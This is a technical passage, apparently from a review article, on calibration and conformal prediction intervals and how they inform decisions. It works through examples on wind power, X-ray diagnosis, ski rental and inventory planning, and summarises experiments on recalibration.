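Checking coverage by season works only if someone thinks of checking seasons. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, developed a check that uses only the intervals and the outcomes. It is based on a strict standard called auto-calibration. A 90% interval meets this standard if, among all the occasions when the forecaster issues that particular interval, 5% of outcomes fall below it and 5% above it. They split the average interval score into three parts:

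average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score from issuing the best single interval every time. The other two parts depend on the correct interval for each group of occasions on which the forecaster issued the same interval. Discrimination is how much better these correct intervals score than the best single interval. Miscalibration is how much worse the forecaster's own intervals score than the correct ones, and it is zero only if the forecaster's intervals are auto-calibrated.

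Consider a wind farm with an average output of 100 megawatts. Output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts in steady weather and 20 in changeable weather, and each kind of weather occurs on half of the days. The forecaster can tell them apart in advance but exaggerates the difference:

| Weather | Interval issued | Its coverage | Correct 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 ± 13.4 | 82% | 100 ± 16.4 |
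| Changeable | 100 ± 46.5 | 98% | 100 ± 32.9 |

Average coverage is exactly 90%, so multiplying every width by one factor would change nothing. The decomposition, however, shows a clear problem:

70.50 − 8.62 + 7.75 = 69.63

Knowing the weather could improve the score by 8.62, but the badly chosen widths cancel out 7.75 of that gain. With the correct intervals, the average score would be 61.88.

Forecasters rarely issue exactly the same interval twice, so an analyst usually can't calculate these parts directly. Allen and colleagues estimate them with a form of isotonic regression, which assumes that outcomes tend to be higher when the ends of the interval are higher. This makes the check practical, but it tests a slightly weaker standard than auto-calibration.

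The miscalibration term can also be zero despite a serious failure. If the forecaster ignored the weather and always issued 100 ± 26.1, coverage would be 99% in steady weather and 81% in changeable weather. Miscalibration would still be zero because the interval is correct over all days combined. Only the discrimination term, also zero, would show that the forecaster was not using the weather.

### Calibrating each group separately

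The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of case. With enough past days of each kind, the wind farm's intervals would cover 90% of outcomes in both kinds of weather. They would also be 18% narrower on average, because the forecaster had been adding far more width than necessary on changeable days.

But every group needs its own calibration data. With 100 past errors in a group, conformal prediction has a 6% chance of producing intervals whose actual coverage is below 85%, as described earlier. With 20 such groups, each calibrated on separate data, there is about a 70% chance that at least one has coverage that low.

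Duerst and Schöley also tested intervals taken directly from the raw quantiles of past errors, without fitting a smooth seasonal curve. These covered only 86% of outcomes over the year, probably because they fitted chance variation in past errors. The smooth curve did better because it combines information from neighboring weeks.

An analyst can also use coverage within groups to choose between methods. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) notes that earlier procedures for choosing among conformal methods mainly looked for narrow intervals, and proposes choosing by conditional coverage instead. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) compares methods by how far their miss rates depart from the target across inputs. Choosing this way can reduce coverage, because a method may look best on one set of data by chance. *Valid Selection among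 Conformal Sets* (2025) shows how to preserve coverage within groups when choosing among several intervals, but the candidate intervals have to start at a higher nominal level.

### Why no method can protect every individual

Dividing cases into smaller and smaller groups cannot guarantee the stated coverage for every individual without further assumptions, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They imagine a doctor who uses 95% intervals to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients made up 5% of the total and the intervals were right for everyone else.

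Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a method can guarantee 95% coverage for every exact kind of patient, whatever the distribution, only if its intervals have infinite average width. Suppose a doctor records a continuous measurement, such as weight. No past patient matches the new one exactly, and patients within a tiny range of the new one might respond quite differently from everyone else. The existing data would almost certainly look the same however those patients responded. To guarantee coverage in every case, the method has to include each possible response in its interval at least 95% of the time. The range of possible responses is unbounded, so the average width is infinite.

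Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to issue 99.5% intervals. These miss only 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in a single group containing 10% of patients, that group's miss rate would be 0.5% ÷ 10% = 5%. For bell-shaped errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and conformal prediction would need at least 199 past errors to produce them. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it must guarantee this coverage for every possible group of that size without assumptions about the distribution.

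The theorem still allows useful compromises. A forecaster can choose a limited set of groups in advance, such as seasons or patients with similar characteristics, and Barber and colleagues give a method for this. How much wider the intervals become depends on how complex the set of groups is. Another option is to assume that similar cases behave similarly, which rules out the unusual distributions used in the proof. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) instead relaxes the target, using an average that gives extra weight to high miss rates. For example, miss rates of 2% and 18% have an ordinary average of 10%, but a root-mean-square average of 12.8%.

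### Acting only on the most promising cases

Suppose the wind farm's operator sells power in advance only when the forecast interval is less than 30 megawatts wide. The operator therefore sells in advance only in steady weather, when the original intervals cover 82% of outcomes. The average coverage of 90% is correct, but it includes changeable days on which the operator does nothing. On the days when the operator does sell in advance, outcomes fall outside the interval 1.8 times as often as stated.

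People often use forecasts to choose which cases to follow up, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* warns that coverage among those cases may be far below the nominal level. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds and studies the ten with the highest results. The compounds' true strengths and the test's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A 90% interval extends 1.64 units on either side of each test result, but among the top ten it contains the true strength less than 40% of the time. Many of those compounds reached the top partly because the test overestimated them, so their intervals are too high.

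Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, developed a conformal method that guarantees coverage among the selected cases. It calibrates the interval only on past cases that are comparable with the new one after selection. If the operator's rule depends only on each day's own forecast, this is easy:

1. Apply the selection rule to the past days in the calibration set.
2. Keep only the days that pass.
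3. Rank the errors on those days and set the new interval in the usual way.

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) had used the same idea, but its theory excluded many rules, such as choosing the top ten. That rule is difficult to handle because whether a compound reaches the top ten depends on the other compounds being tested. Jin and Ren's method handles such rules by forming the new calibration set from each past compound that would have been selected if it had taken the new compound's place.

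The guarantee may require much wider intervals. In the laboratory example, intervals centered on the test results would have to extend about 2.8 units on either side to cover 90% of the selected compounds. Selection does less harm when the forecasts already allow for the noise in their inputs, so halving every test result before calibrating would be better. On this scale, where the average strength is zero, half the test result is the best estimate of a compound's true strength. The interval would then extend only 1.16 units on either side and cover 90% of compounds at every test result, including the top ten.

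Selection also leaves less calibration data. A finite 90% interval requires nine errors, so if 2% of past cases pass the rule, a forecaster needs about 450 past cases. The rule also has to refer to the original interval, not the corrected one. The wind farm's interval in steady weather is 26.8 megawatts wide before correction and 32.9 after, so the operator's limit of 30 would exclude every corrected interval.

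Some rules depend on the order of past events, such as a rule to stop trading after two misses in a row. Jin and Ren's guarantee doesn't cover these rules because it requires that reordering the calibration cases would not change the selection. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) extends the approach to order-dependent rules with a method based on permutation tests.

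### Intervals for the average outcome

*PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee to people who act on particular predictions. The method groups cases whose predictions fall in the same interval and guarantees that the group's average outcome also lies in that interval. For example, a hospital might learn that among patients with a predicted risk between 20% and 60%, the true share who fall ill is also in that range.

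The method tests many possible intervals on calibration data. It accepts an interval only if the observed average is far enough from both ends, by a margin of

2 × √(log(K²/δ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of calibration cases in the interval, K is the number of steps the method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one interval is wrong. With 20 steps, a δ of 5% and 1,000 patients in the interval, the margin is 19 percentage points. The method would accept the interval from 20% to 60% only if between 39% and 41% of those patients had fallen ill. An interval with 1,000 patients would have to be at least 38 points wide, and one with 10,000 patients at least 12.

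This guarantee applies to the group's average, not to individual outcomes, so it doesn't solve the wind farm's problem. The farm's forecast and its average output are both 100 megawatts, so an interval from 95 to 105 would satisfy the definition even though output would fall inside it on only about 29% of days. The method suits an insurer whose gains and losses average out over many similar customers, but someone who needs a safety margin for a single day still needs a prediction interval.

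### Adjusting the interval as outcomes arrive

Conditions can also change after calibration. Errors from calm years are a poor guide to a financial crisis, and splitting them into groups doesn't help if none of the groups resembles the crisis. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the interval's level after each outcome:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

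As before, α is the target miss rate, here 10%. The method uses the rate α(t) to calculate the interval in period t, and miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside that interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. Each miss then lowers α(t) by 0.45 percentage points, which usually widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.05 points, so it takes nine hits to reverse one miss. Five misses in a row reduce α(t) from 10% to 7.75%, making the next interval wide enough to have covered 92.25% of past errors.

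A larger step size makes the method react faster, but the intervals vary more in width. With a very small step size, the method behaves almost like ordinary conformal prediction.

The long-run share of misses approaches the target however the data change. To see why, add up all the adjustments over T periods:

number of misses − αT = (α(1) − α(T + 1)) ÷ γ

The right side can't grow without limit. If α(t) falls below zero, the method issues an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so α(t) starts to rise again. If it rises above 1, the method issues an empty interval, which always misses. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Gibbs and Candès conclude that the share of misses differs from the target by at most

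(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) ÷ (γT)

With a starting rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, this limit is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 periods. It falls to 1 point only after 18,100 periods, which is more than 70 years of trading days. The same equation gives a tighter limit on excess misses. There can be at most (0.1 + 0.005) ÷ 0.005 = 21 more misses than the target, so at most 121 in the first 1,000 periods.

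The guarantee relies on infinitely wide intervals, which no one can act on. If the first 23 intervals all missed, the method would make the next seven infinitely wide. Azizi and colleagues limited the width when they used the method for cyclones, so they gave up the theoretical guarantee.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of daily stock volatility, refitting the forecasting model each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. For four of the 12 stocks they examined, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals strayed far from 90%, falling sharply for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over 500-day periods stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They featured those four because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

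### A run of misses inside a good average

Coverage averaged over 500 days can hide a crisis in which every interval fails. Suppose a bank's 90% intervals cover 95% of outcomes on 460 ordinary days and none on the 40 trading days of a two-month crisis. Overall coverage is 87.4%, less than two standard errors below 90%, so the bank could easily put the shortfall down to chance.

The adaptive method doesn't rule out such a run. Suppose it produces 900 hits followed by 100 misses. During the hits, α(t) rises from 10% to 55%, so the intervals become much narrower relative to past errors. During the misses, α(t) falls back to 10%. The overall miss rate is exactly on target, but all the misses come together, and a shop with enough cash to survive ten separate shortages might not survive ten in a row. This is an extreme case, because such narrow intervals would normally miss much sooner, but it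 shows how a long calm period can leave the intervals far too narrow when conditions suddenly change.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this average over the whole stream a weaker guarantee, which applies when the data may change in arbitrary and unknown ways. A forecaster who can assume that changes are small or gradual can get stronger guarantees. For example, Gibbs and Candès show that when changes are small and the forecasting method is simple, their intervals have approximately correct coverage at most times.

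Late outcomes make sudden changes harder to handle. In Azizi and colleagues' test, the forecasts looked 24 hours ahead and came every six hours, so four intervals in a row could miss before the first outcome was known. The adaptive intervals covered 91.0% of outcomes overall, but their coverage also fell short during rapid intensification. A storm can strengthen dangerously in a single day, before the method has widened the intervals enough.

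### Recalibrating a whole distribution over time

Adaptive conformal inference corrects an interval at one level. A shop that uses the 80% quantile for some products and the 99% quantile for others needs a correction for the whole forecast distribution. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, developed an online version of quantile recalibration for this purpose. It works as follows:

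1. Divide the probability scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins, such as 20 bins of 5 percentage points, and give each bin its own small correction program.
2. When a new forecast arrives, take the probability it gives for an outcome at or below some value, such as 93% for demand of at most 120 units.
3. Find the bin for that probability and replace it with the current output of the bin's program, perhaps 88%. Doing this for every value corrects the whole distribution.
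4. When the outcome arrives, update the programs, so that their outputs move toward the observed frequencies.

Deshpande and colleagues proved that the calibration error eventually falls below a chosen tolerance, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. They also proved that recalibration can't make the forecasts much worse on average, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards forecast distributions for being both calibrated and sharp. The adaptive conformal method has no such guarantee about overall accuracy, so it could achieve the right coverage with intervals that are far too wide in some periods and too narrow in others.

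In tests on four data sets, the method reduced the final calibration error by 65% to 79%. For forecasts of the number of comments on Facebook posts, the error fell from 0.251 to 0.052. The best results came from a version that chooses some of its probabilities at random. Randomness helps against an opponent who could otherwise predict each forecast and choose the outcome that made it wrong. But it can also produce different forecasts from the same data, which may be awkward for a company that has to explain its stock orders.

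The calibration guarantee is again an average over all periods and all kinds of case. In the long run, 90% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile, but the share can differ in winter, in the past month, or among the forecasts that someone acts on. A user who depends on one of these subsets has to count its misses separately, and with only 30 outcomes, they would often fail to notice that the true coverage was 80% rather than 90%.

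## Is a calibrated interval enough to choose an action?

For the stock orders described earlier, a calibrated interval is enough if its upper end is the right quantile of demand. Many other decisions depend on several outcomes at once. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, studied one in which a doctor has to act on a chest X-ray before knowing what is wrong with the patient. They drew up this payoff table with the help of AI, and higher scores are better:

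| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

When outcomes are categories, a forecast can give a prediction set instead of an interval. This is a list of outcomes meant to include the true one with a stated probability. A set is enough for a doctor who wants a score that is guaranteed with, say, 90% probability, but a doctor who wants the best average score, known as expected utility, needs the probability of each outcome.

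### Acting on calibrated probabilities

Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 70% chance of being normal, 20% of having COVID-19, and 5% each of pneumonia and lung opacity. Weighting each action's scores by these probabilities gives 7.05 for no action, 5.25 for testing, 3.75 for quarantine and 2.70 for antibiotics, so the doctor should send the patient home.

Treating calibrated probabilities as true is the best policy among those that use only the forecast. Of all the patients who receive this forecast, 70% really are normal and 20% really have COVID-19, so taking no action does score 7.05 on average. A policy that uses only the forecast can't tell these patients apart, and no other action has a higher average for the group. The same argument applies to every other forecast and payoff table.

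A doctor may do better by also examining the patient or by using a more informative model. Like the climatological forecaster described earlier, a model can be calibrated while ignoring the case at hand, as Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. If half of all patients are normal and half have COVID-19, the doctor's best average score is 6 with such a model and 10 with one that always identifies the condition.

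A prediction set doesn't contain the probabilities this policy needs. For the patient above, the set {normal, COVID-19} has 90% coverage. It would also have 90% coverage for a second patient with a 20% chance of being normal and a 70% chance of COVID-19, but the best action for that patient is quarantine, with an expected score of 7.75. A doctor who sees only the set can't tell which patient to send home and which to isolate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*: a set doesn't show how credible each item in it is, so the best way to use it is undefined.

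Calibrated probabilities are harder to get than sets, though. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, it can issue 286 different forecasts for four conditions and 92,378 for ten, and full calibration requires each one to match the observed frequencies. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for a cautious user. It requires forecasts to be right on average among the cases where they lead to the same action, so the X-ray table needs only four groups. The user then knows less about the true frequencies, but acting on the forecast still gives the best worst-case average result over the frequencies that remain possible.

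### A result guaranteed with high probability

Suppose the doctor wants the best score that can be guaranteed with 90% probability, which is the value at risk. For the first patient, taking no action has a value at risk of 0, because there is a 25% chance of pneumonia or COVID-19. Testing has a value at risk of 4, the highest of the four actions.

The doctor can find this action from the set {normal, COVID-19} alone by using the worst-case rule, which selects the action whose lowest score within the set is highest. The lowest scores are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for testing. With this payoff table, the rule selects no action, antibiotics or quarantine only if the set contains a single condition, and it selects testing for every larger set.

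The guarantee follows from coverage. Whenever the set contains the true condition, the chosen action scores at least as high as its lowest score within the set. With 90% coverage, the action therefore reaches that lowest score at least 90% of the time. If actual coverage is only 80%, the guarantee drops to 80%.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose another method recommends an action and guarantees a score that the action reaches with 90% probability. All the conditions for which the action reaches that score form a prediction set with 90% coverage, and applying the worst-case rule to this set guarantees a score at least as high. In the paper with the X-ray table, Kiyani and colleagues used this idea to prove that someone who wants such a guarantee can do just as well with prediction sets, provided that the sets are designed for the payoffs.

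The design matters because sets with equal coverage can differ greatly in value. Suppose a patient has an 85% chance of COVID-19 and a 5% chance of each other condition. The sets {COVID-19, normal} and {COVID-19, lung opacity} both contain two conditions and have 90% coverage. Under the worst-case rule, the chosen action is to order tests in both cases, but the guaranteed score is only 4 with the first set and 8 with the second.

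### How Risk-Averse Calibration designs the sets

Kiyani and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration. It takes a model's probabilities, which need not be calibrated, and works as follows:

1. For each patient and each possible level of coverage, find the action with the highest score that the model's probabilities guarantee at that level.
2. Choose each patient's coverage by adding a reward, β, for every unit of coverage to the guaranteed score and maximizing the total. A larger β leads to more coverage and lower guaranteed scores.
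3. Form the set of all conditions for which the chosen action reaches its guaranteed score.
4. Find the smallest β for which the sets reach the target coverage on the calibration set, counting the new patient as one more case. Because the new patient's condition is unknown, repeat this for each candidate condition and keep those that fall inside their own set.
5. Apply the worst-case rule to the result.

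As with other conformal methods, the coverage guarantee requires exchangeability but not a good model. A poor model only makes the promised scores lower.

Step 2 is what makes the sets efficient, but it can also expose some patients to much more risk than others. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, the model's probabilities are correct, and the target is 85%:

| Forecast | Without full coverage | With full coverage |
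|---|---|---|
| Normal 60%, COVID-19 40% | No action, 10 guaranteed at 60% | Testing, 4 guaranteed |
| Normal 95%, COVID-19 5% | No action, 10 guaranteed at 95% | Testing, 4 guaranteed |
| Pneumonia 60%, COVID-19 40% | Antibiotics, 10 guaranteed at 60% | Testing, 7 guaranteed |

Full coverage lowers the promised score by 3 points for the third kind of patient and by 6 for the others. The best plan is to give full coverage only to the third kind. Average coverage is then (60 + 95 + 100) ÷ 3 = 85%, and the average promised score is 9. If each kind had to reach 85% separately, the average score would be 7. But under the best plan, the doctor sends the first kind of patient home with a 40% chance of COVID-19. Among all patients sent home, the promise fails 22.5% of the time, more than the 15% the doctor accepted.

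*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring the stated coverage separately among the patients who receive each action. In the example, if patients with the same forecast must get the same treatment, the doctor would then have to test the first kind of patient too. Coverage by action is harder to arrange than coverage by season or age group, because the groups depend on the actions, which depend on the prediction sets. In tests on two real data sets, the paper's method had far fewer misses within each action than other conformal methods, with competitive average scores. Its sets always lead to a policy that meets the stricter guarantee, but the theory is less complete than before, because a policy that doesn't use prediction sets may score higher.

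### What caution gains and costs

In the X-ray experiment, Kiyani and colleagues trained an image model on 70% of a public database, calibrated it on 10% and tested it on the rest. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average score, but more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19 received no action. Risk-Averse Calibration at a 98% level reduced that share to below 10%, while lowering the average score by less than 5%. At every level tested, the algorithm also guaranteed higher scores than the worst-case rule did with three other kinds of conformal set.

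A second experiment used film ratings from one to five stars. Recommending a film scored its rating minus three, and not recommending it scored zero. At a 95% level, the algorithm recommended 75% fewer films that the user would rate one or two stars, but it lowered the average score by 15%, which is a large drop when the worst mistake loses only two points.

The COVID-19 result is a weaker argument against maximizing the average than it seems. Under the payoff table, a patient's chance of being ill must be below about 46% for taking no action to beat testing. The forecasts must therefore have given most of the COVID-19 patients a fairly low chance of illness, so part of the problem was the model. The table also treats sending home a patient with COVID-19 as only slightly worse than giving needless antibiotics, with a loss of 10 points compared with 8. A doctor who finds the 60% unacceptable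 probably disagrees with those payoffs, and could correct them and still maximize the average.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, tested higher stakes. They subtracted the scores from 10 to get losses, then multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, so that sending home a patient with COVID-19 carried a loss of 100. If COVID-19 is the only possible illness, a doctor who minimizes expected loss should now send a patient home only if the probability of COVID-19 is below about 6%, compared with 43% before the losses were multiplied.

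The worst-case rule ignores this change whenever the set is {normal}. It chooses no action whether a missed case of COVID-19 costs 10 or 100, because COVID-19 is outside the set. Wang and Dobriban therefore derived a rule for people who care about expected loss but know only the set and its coverage. At worst, the most harmful outcome inside the set has probability 1 − α, and the most harmful one outside has probability α. If the outside loss is larger, the highest possible expected loss is

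worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

Otherwise, the value is the worst loss inside the set. With a 90% set of {normal} and the higher stakes, no action has a value of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Testing has a lower value, 6, so the doctor should test. With the original losses, no action has a value of only 1, so the doctor should send the patient home as before.

The experiments showed the same pattern. With the original losses, Wang and Dobriban's method performed much like Risk-Averse Calibration, with slightly higher average losses and fewer critical mistakes. With the higher stakes, Risk-Averse Calibration's losses rose sharply as the permitted miss rate increased, while Wang and Dobriban's method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Its average loss nearly matched that of acting on calibrated probabilities, so even with a better rule, the sets gave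 no advantage in average loss.

### When the set is too wide to help

Yes-or-no outcomes are the hardest case for prediction sets. Suppose a hospital wants sets with 95% coverage for every patient at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient with a 6% risk and one with a 94% risk would both get the set {yes, no}, because neither answer alone reaches 95%. A nurse couldn't use the sets to decide which patient to see first, although the probabilities make the choice obvious.

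*Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) compares the two kinds of forecast in the ski rental problem. For example, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, without knowing how many days they will ski. Renting for 100 days and then buying never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. The paper's rule uses a calibrated probability v that the skier will ski more than 100 days. If v is at most 80%, the skier still buys after 100 days; otherwise, they buy after 100 × √((1 − v)/v) days.

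For example, suppose there is a 90% chance of skiing for 200 days and a 10% chance of skiing for 50. A 95% interval has to include both, and an earlier algorithm based on such intervals then rents for the full 100 days before buying. Its cost is on average 1.9 times the best possible. The calibrated rule buys after about 33 days, and its cost is on average 1.47 times the best possible.

Shen and colleagues also proved that calibrated predictions do better for a family of cases, but the proof requires a very accurate forecaster. If 30% of skiers have long seasons, the mean squared error of the probabilities must be below 0.0225, whereas predicting 30% for every skier gives an error of 0.21. A forecaster who could separate the skiers that well could also give them narrow intervals. Given only the 30% figure, a skier following the calibrated rule would rent for 100 days, the same as under the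 interval rule.

Their more practical test used Citi Bike rides in New York, where the choice was between paying by the minute and buying a pass, with break-even points from about 4 to 16 minutes. The calibrated rule performed best on average when the forecasts came from a small neural network, although the results depended on the distribution of ride lengths. The interval method used a different model, which predicted ride length, so the form of the forecast may not explain the whole difference in performance.

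The second problem was scheduling jobs of unknown urgency, such as medical scans that a specialist has to review. Shen and colleagues tested it with sepsis predictions from a model trained on 110,204 hospital admissions. Detailed calibrated probabilities consistently led to lower delay costs than a forecast with only two possible values, which gives many patients the same priority, so they are ordered at random. The experiment didn't include conformal sets, but a method that outputs {yes, no} for most patients would create even more ties.

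### Knowing in advance what a rule will cost

Before adopting a rule, a hospital may want to know how much its mistakes will cost. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, show that forecasts with the right coverage on average can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a hospital has two equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Forecast length of stay | Actual length of stay | Forecast chance of leaving within 3 days | Actual chance |
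|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay | Evenly spread over 0–4 days | Evenly spread over 2–4 days | 75% | 50% |
| Long stay | Evenly spread over 2–10 days | Evenly spread over 2–6 days | 12.5% | 25% |

Short-stay outcomes always fall in the upper half of their forecast and long-stay outcomes in the lower half. Every quantile is therefore exactly right over all patients, and the reliability curve lies on the diagonal. But if the hospital books a new patient into a bed whenever the forecast chance of the current patient leaving within three days is at least 50%, it books only the short-stay beds. After three days, 50% of those beds are still occupied, rather than the 25% the hospital expected.

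Threshold calibration rules this out. It requires that, for any cutoff, such as three days, and any probability, such as 50%, the forecasts be calibrated separately among the cases above and below that probability. Sahoo and colleagues proved that this is exactly the condition for predicting the average loss correctly under every rule of this kind, however large the loss from each of the two possible mistakes. Their algorithm achieves it by finding the cutoff and probability with the largest calibration error, splitting the cases there, recalibrating each part, and repeating until the largest error is small enough.

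In tests on hospital stays and protein data, threshold calibration reduced the difference between predicted and actual losses more than the other methods did. Actual losses, however, stayed about the same as without recalibration. The hospital would have estimated the losses from its bookings more accurately, but the bookings would have been hardly any better. Sahoo and colleagues warn against confusing accurate loss estimates with good decisions, since a forecast that is the same for every patient can also be threshold calibrated.

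### When there is a safe alternative

Someone who can't judge a recommendation may still have a safe option whose loss is known. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) proposes that analysts attach a certificate to each recommended action, giving an upper limit on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The worst-case rule produces such certificates, and Andrews and Chen proved, independently of Kiyani and colleagues, that no other method produces better ones. Their certificates concern fixed unknown quantities, such as the effect of a housing program, but the arithmetic is the same for future outcomes.

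Suppose losses range from 0 to 10, and a doctor can always refer a patient to a specialist at a loss of 4. The doctor follows the model's recommendation only if its certificate, the stated upper limit on its loss, is 4 or less. If the certificate is valid, the loss is no higher than that of a referral. If it is wrong, which happens at most 10% of the time, the loss is at most 6 higher. The expected loss is therefore at most 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. If the sets behind the certificates cover only 80% of outcomes, this limit rises to 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. A coverage gap of 10 percentage points thus doubles the maximum extra expected loss, from 0.6 to 1.2.

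The certificate can also change which action an analyst should recommend. In one application, Andrews and Chen used noisy estimates of AI language models' quality to choose which model should answer a query. In some cases, a model with a lower but more precise estimate had a better guarantee than the model with the highest estimate.

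## How much has recalibration changed the decisions of automated systems?

In simulations, recalibration has cut a grocery planner's losses by 18% and almost tripled the reward of a program that learns by trial and error. But in the largest test on programs that search for good experiments, it brought no general improvement. The fairest test of its effect is to run the same decision procedure twice with the same model, once with raw and once with recalibrated uncertainty. The main tests of this kind date from 2019 to 2023 and used much smaller models than today's. Other studies changed the model as well, so they can't show how much calibration contributed.

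### Ordering perishable food

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of changing only the calibration of a model that forecast demand for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The model, a neural network, learned from sales up to May 2016 and then forecast a probability distribution for demand on each of the next five days. For every day from June to August 2016, a planning program drew 5,000 random five-day sequences of orders, used the forecast to estimate the outcome of each, and placed the first order of the best sequence. The program lost one point for each unit that spoiled and each unit of unmet demand. The researchers also tested a simple rule that kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand.

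| | Raw forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts | 1.5 times expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units spoiled | 3,148 | 7,466 | 13,699 |
| Units short | 17,358 | 9,327 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 20,506 | 16,793 | 25,516 |
| Spoiled, as a share of units shipped | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Short, as a share of units shipped | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18%. Malik and colleagues report 14% in their text, but that figure doesn't match their table. The planner avoided almost two units of shortage for each extra unit that spoiled.

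A newsvendor with these equal costs would order the median, whatever the width of the interval. But if food keeps for several days, an unsold unit can still sell tomorrow and costs nothing until it spoils, so the best order is above the median and depends on the width. Recalibration can also move the median itself. The published totals don't separate these effects, so part of the gain may come from correcting forecasts that were too low rather than intervals that were too narrow.

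The experiment also used past sales in place of demand. On days when the real shops ran out of stock, sales were lower than demand, so the simulation probably missed some shortages.

An earlier inventory experiment, by Kuleshov and colleagues in 2018, found a smaller advantage and is weaker evidence because the model changed along with the calibration. It covered one item in four stores. The stores bought each unit for $1.29, sold it for $1.99 and could keep it for five days. The planner earned $61,690 with a recalibrated neural network. That was 1.3% more than the $60,894 it earned with a group of five networks, and 2.7% more than the $60,082 it earned with a network that used another method of estimating uncertainty.

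Kuleshov and colleagues showed that the raw 90% interval missed most outcomes, but they didn't report the profit from the raw forecasts, so the effect of recalibration alone is unknown. The ordering rules may also have hidden some of the benefit. The shop could order only in packs of 12, three days a week, so a small change in the forecast would often have left the order unchanged.

### Learning by trial and error

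Malik and colleagues also tested programs that repeatedly choose among several options and see only the reward of the option they chose. Their program picked the option whose predicted reward had the highest upper bound, so it tried options that looked either promising or uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a reward between 4 and 6 for option A and between 1 and 7 for option B. The program tries B. If the interval for B had been 3 to 5, the program would have chosen A and might never have learned that B was better.

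The researchers ran the program on 2,000 cases from each data set, with and without recalibration, and averaged the total reward over ten runs:

| Data set | Raw | Recalibrated | Change | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (artificial) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 0% | 1,232 |
| Beta (artificial) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 0% | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | +17% | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | +21% | 1,200 |
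| Adult | 131 | 199 | +51% | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | +191% | 1,200 |

The artificial data serve as a control. They fit the model's assumption that rewards depend linearly on the description of each case, so the model's intervals should already have been calibrated, and recalibration made no difference. Rewards rose with recalibration on the real data, which can break that assumption. We would expect this pattern if better calibration caused the gains. The Mushroom result is less certain than the others because the gain of 247 is only slightly larger than the combined margin of error.

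Even after recalibration, the program earned only 17% to 56% of the best possible reward on the real data. Malik and colleagues explain that linear models are too simple for these tasks. Recalibration improved the program's intervals but left the underlying model just as simple, so a better model might have helped more.

In a third test, Malik and colleagues used simulated robots. A group of neural networks predicted how each robot would move, and a planner used those predictions to choose its actions. On all three tasks, the system performed at least as well with recalibrated predictions as without them. On HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged figure learns to run, the recalibrated system matched the previous leading method with half as much practice.

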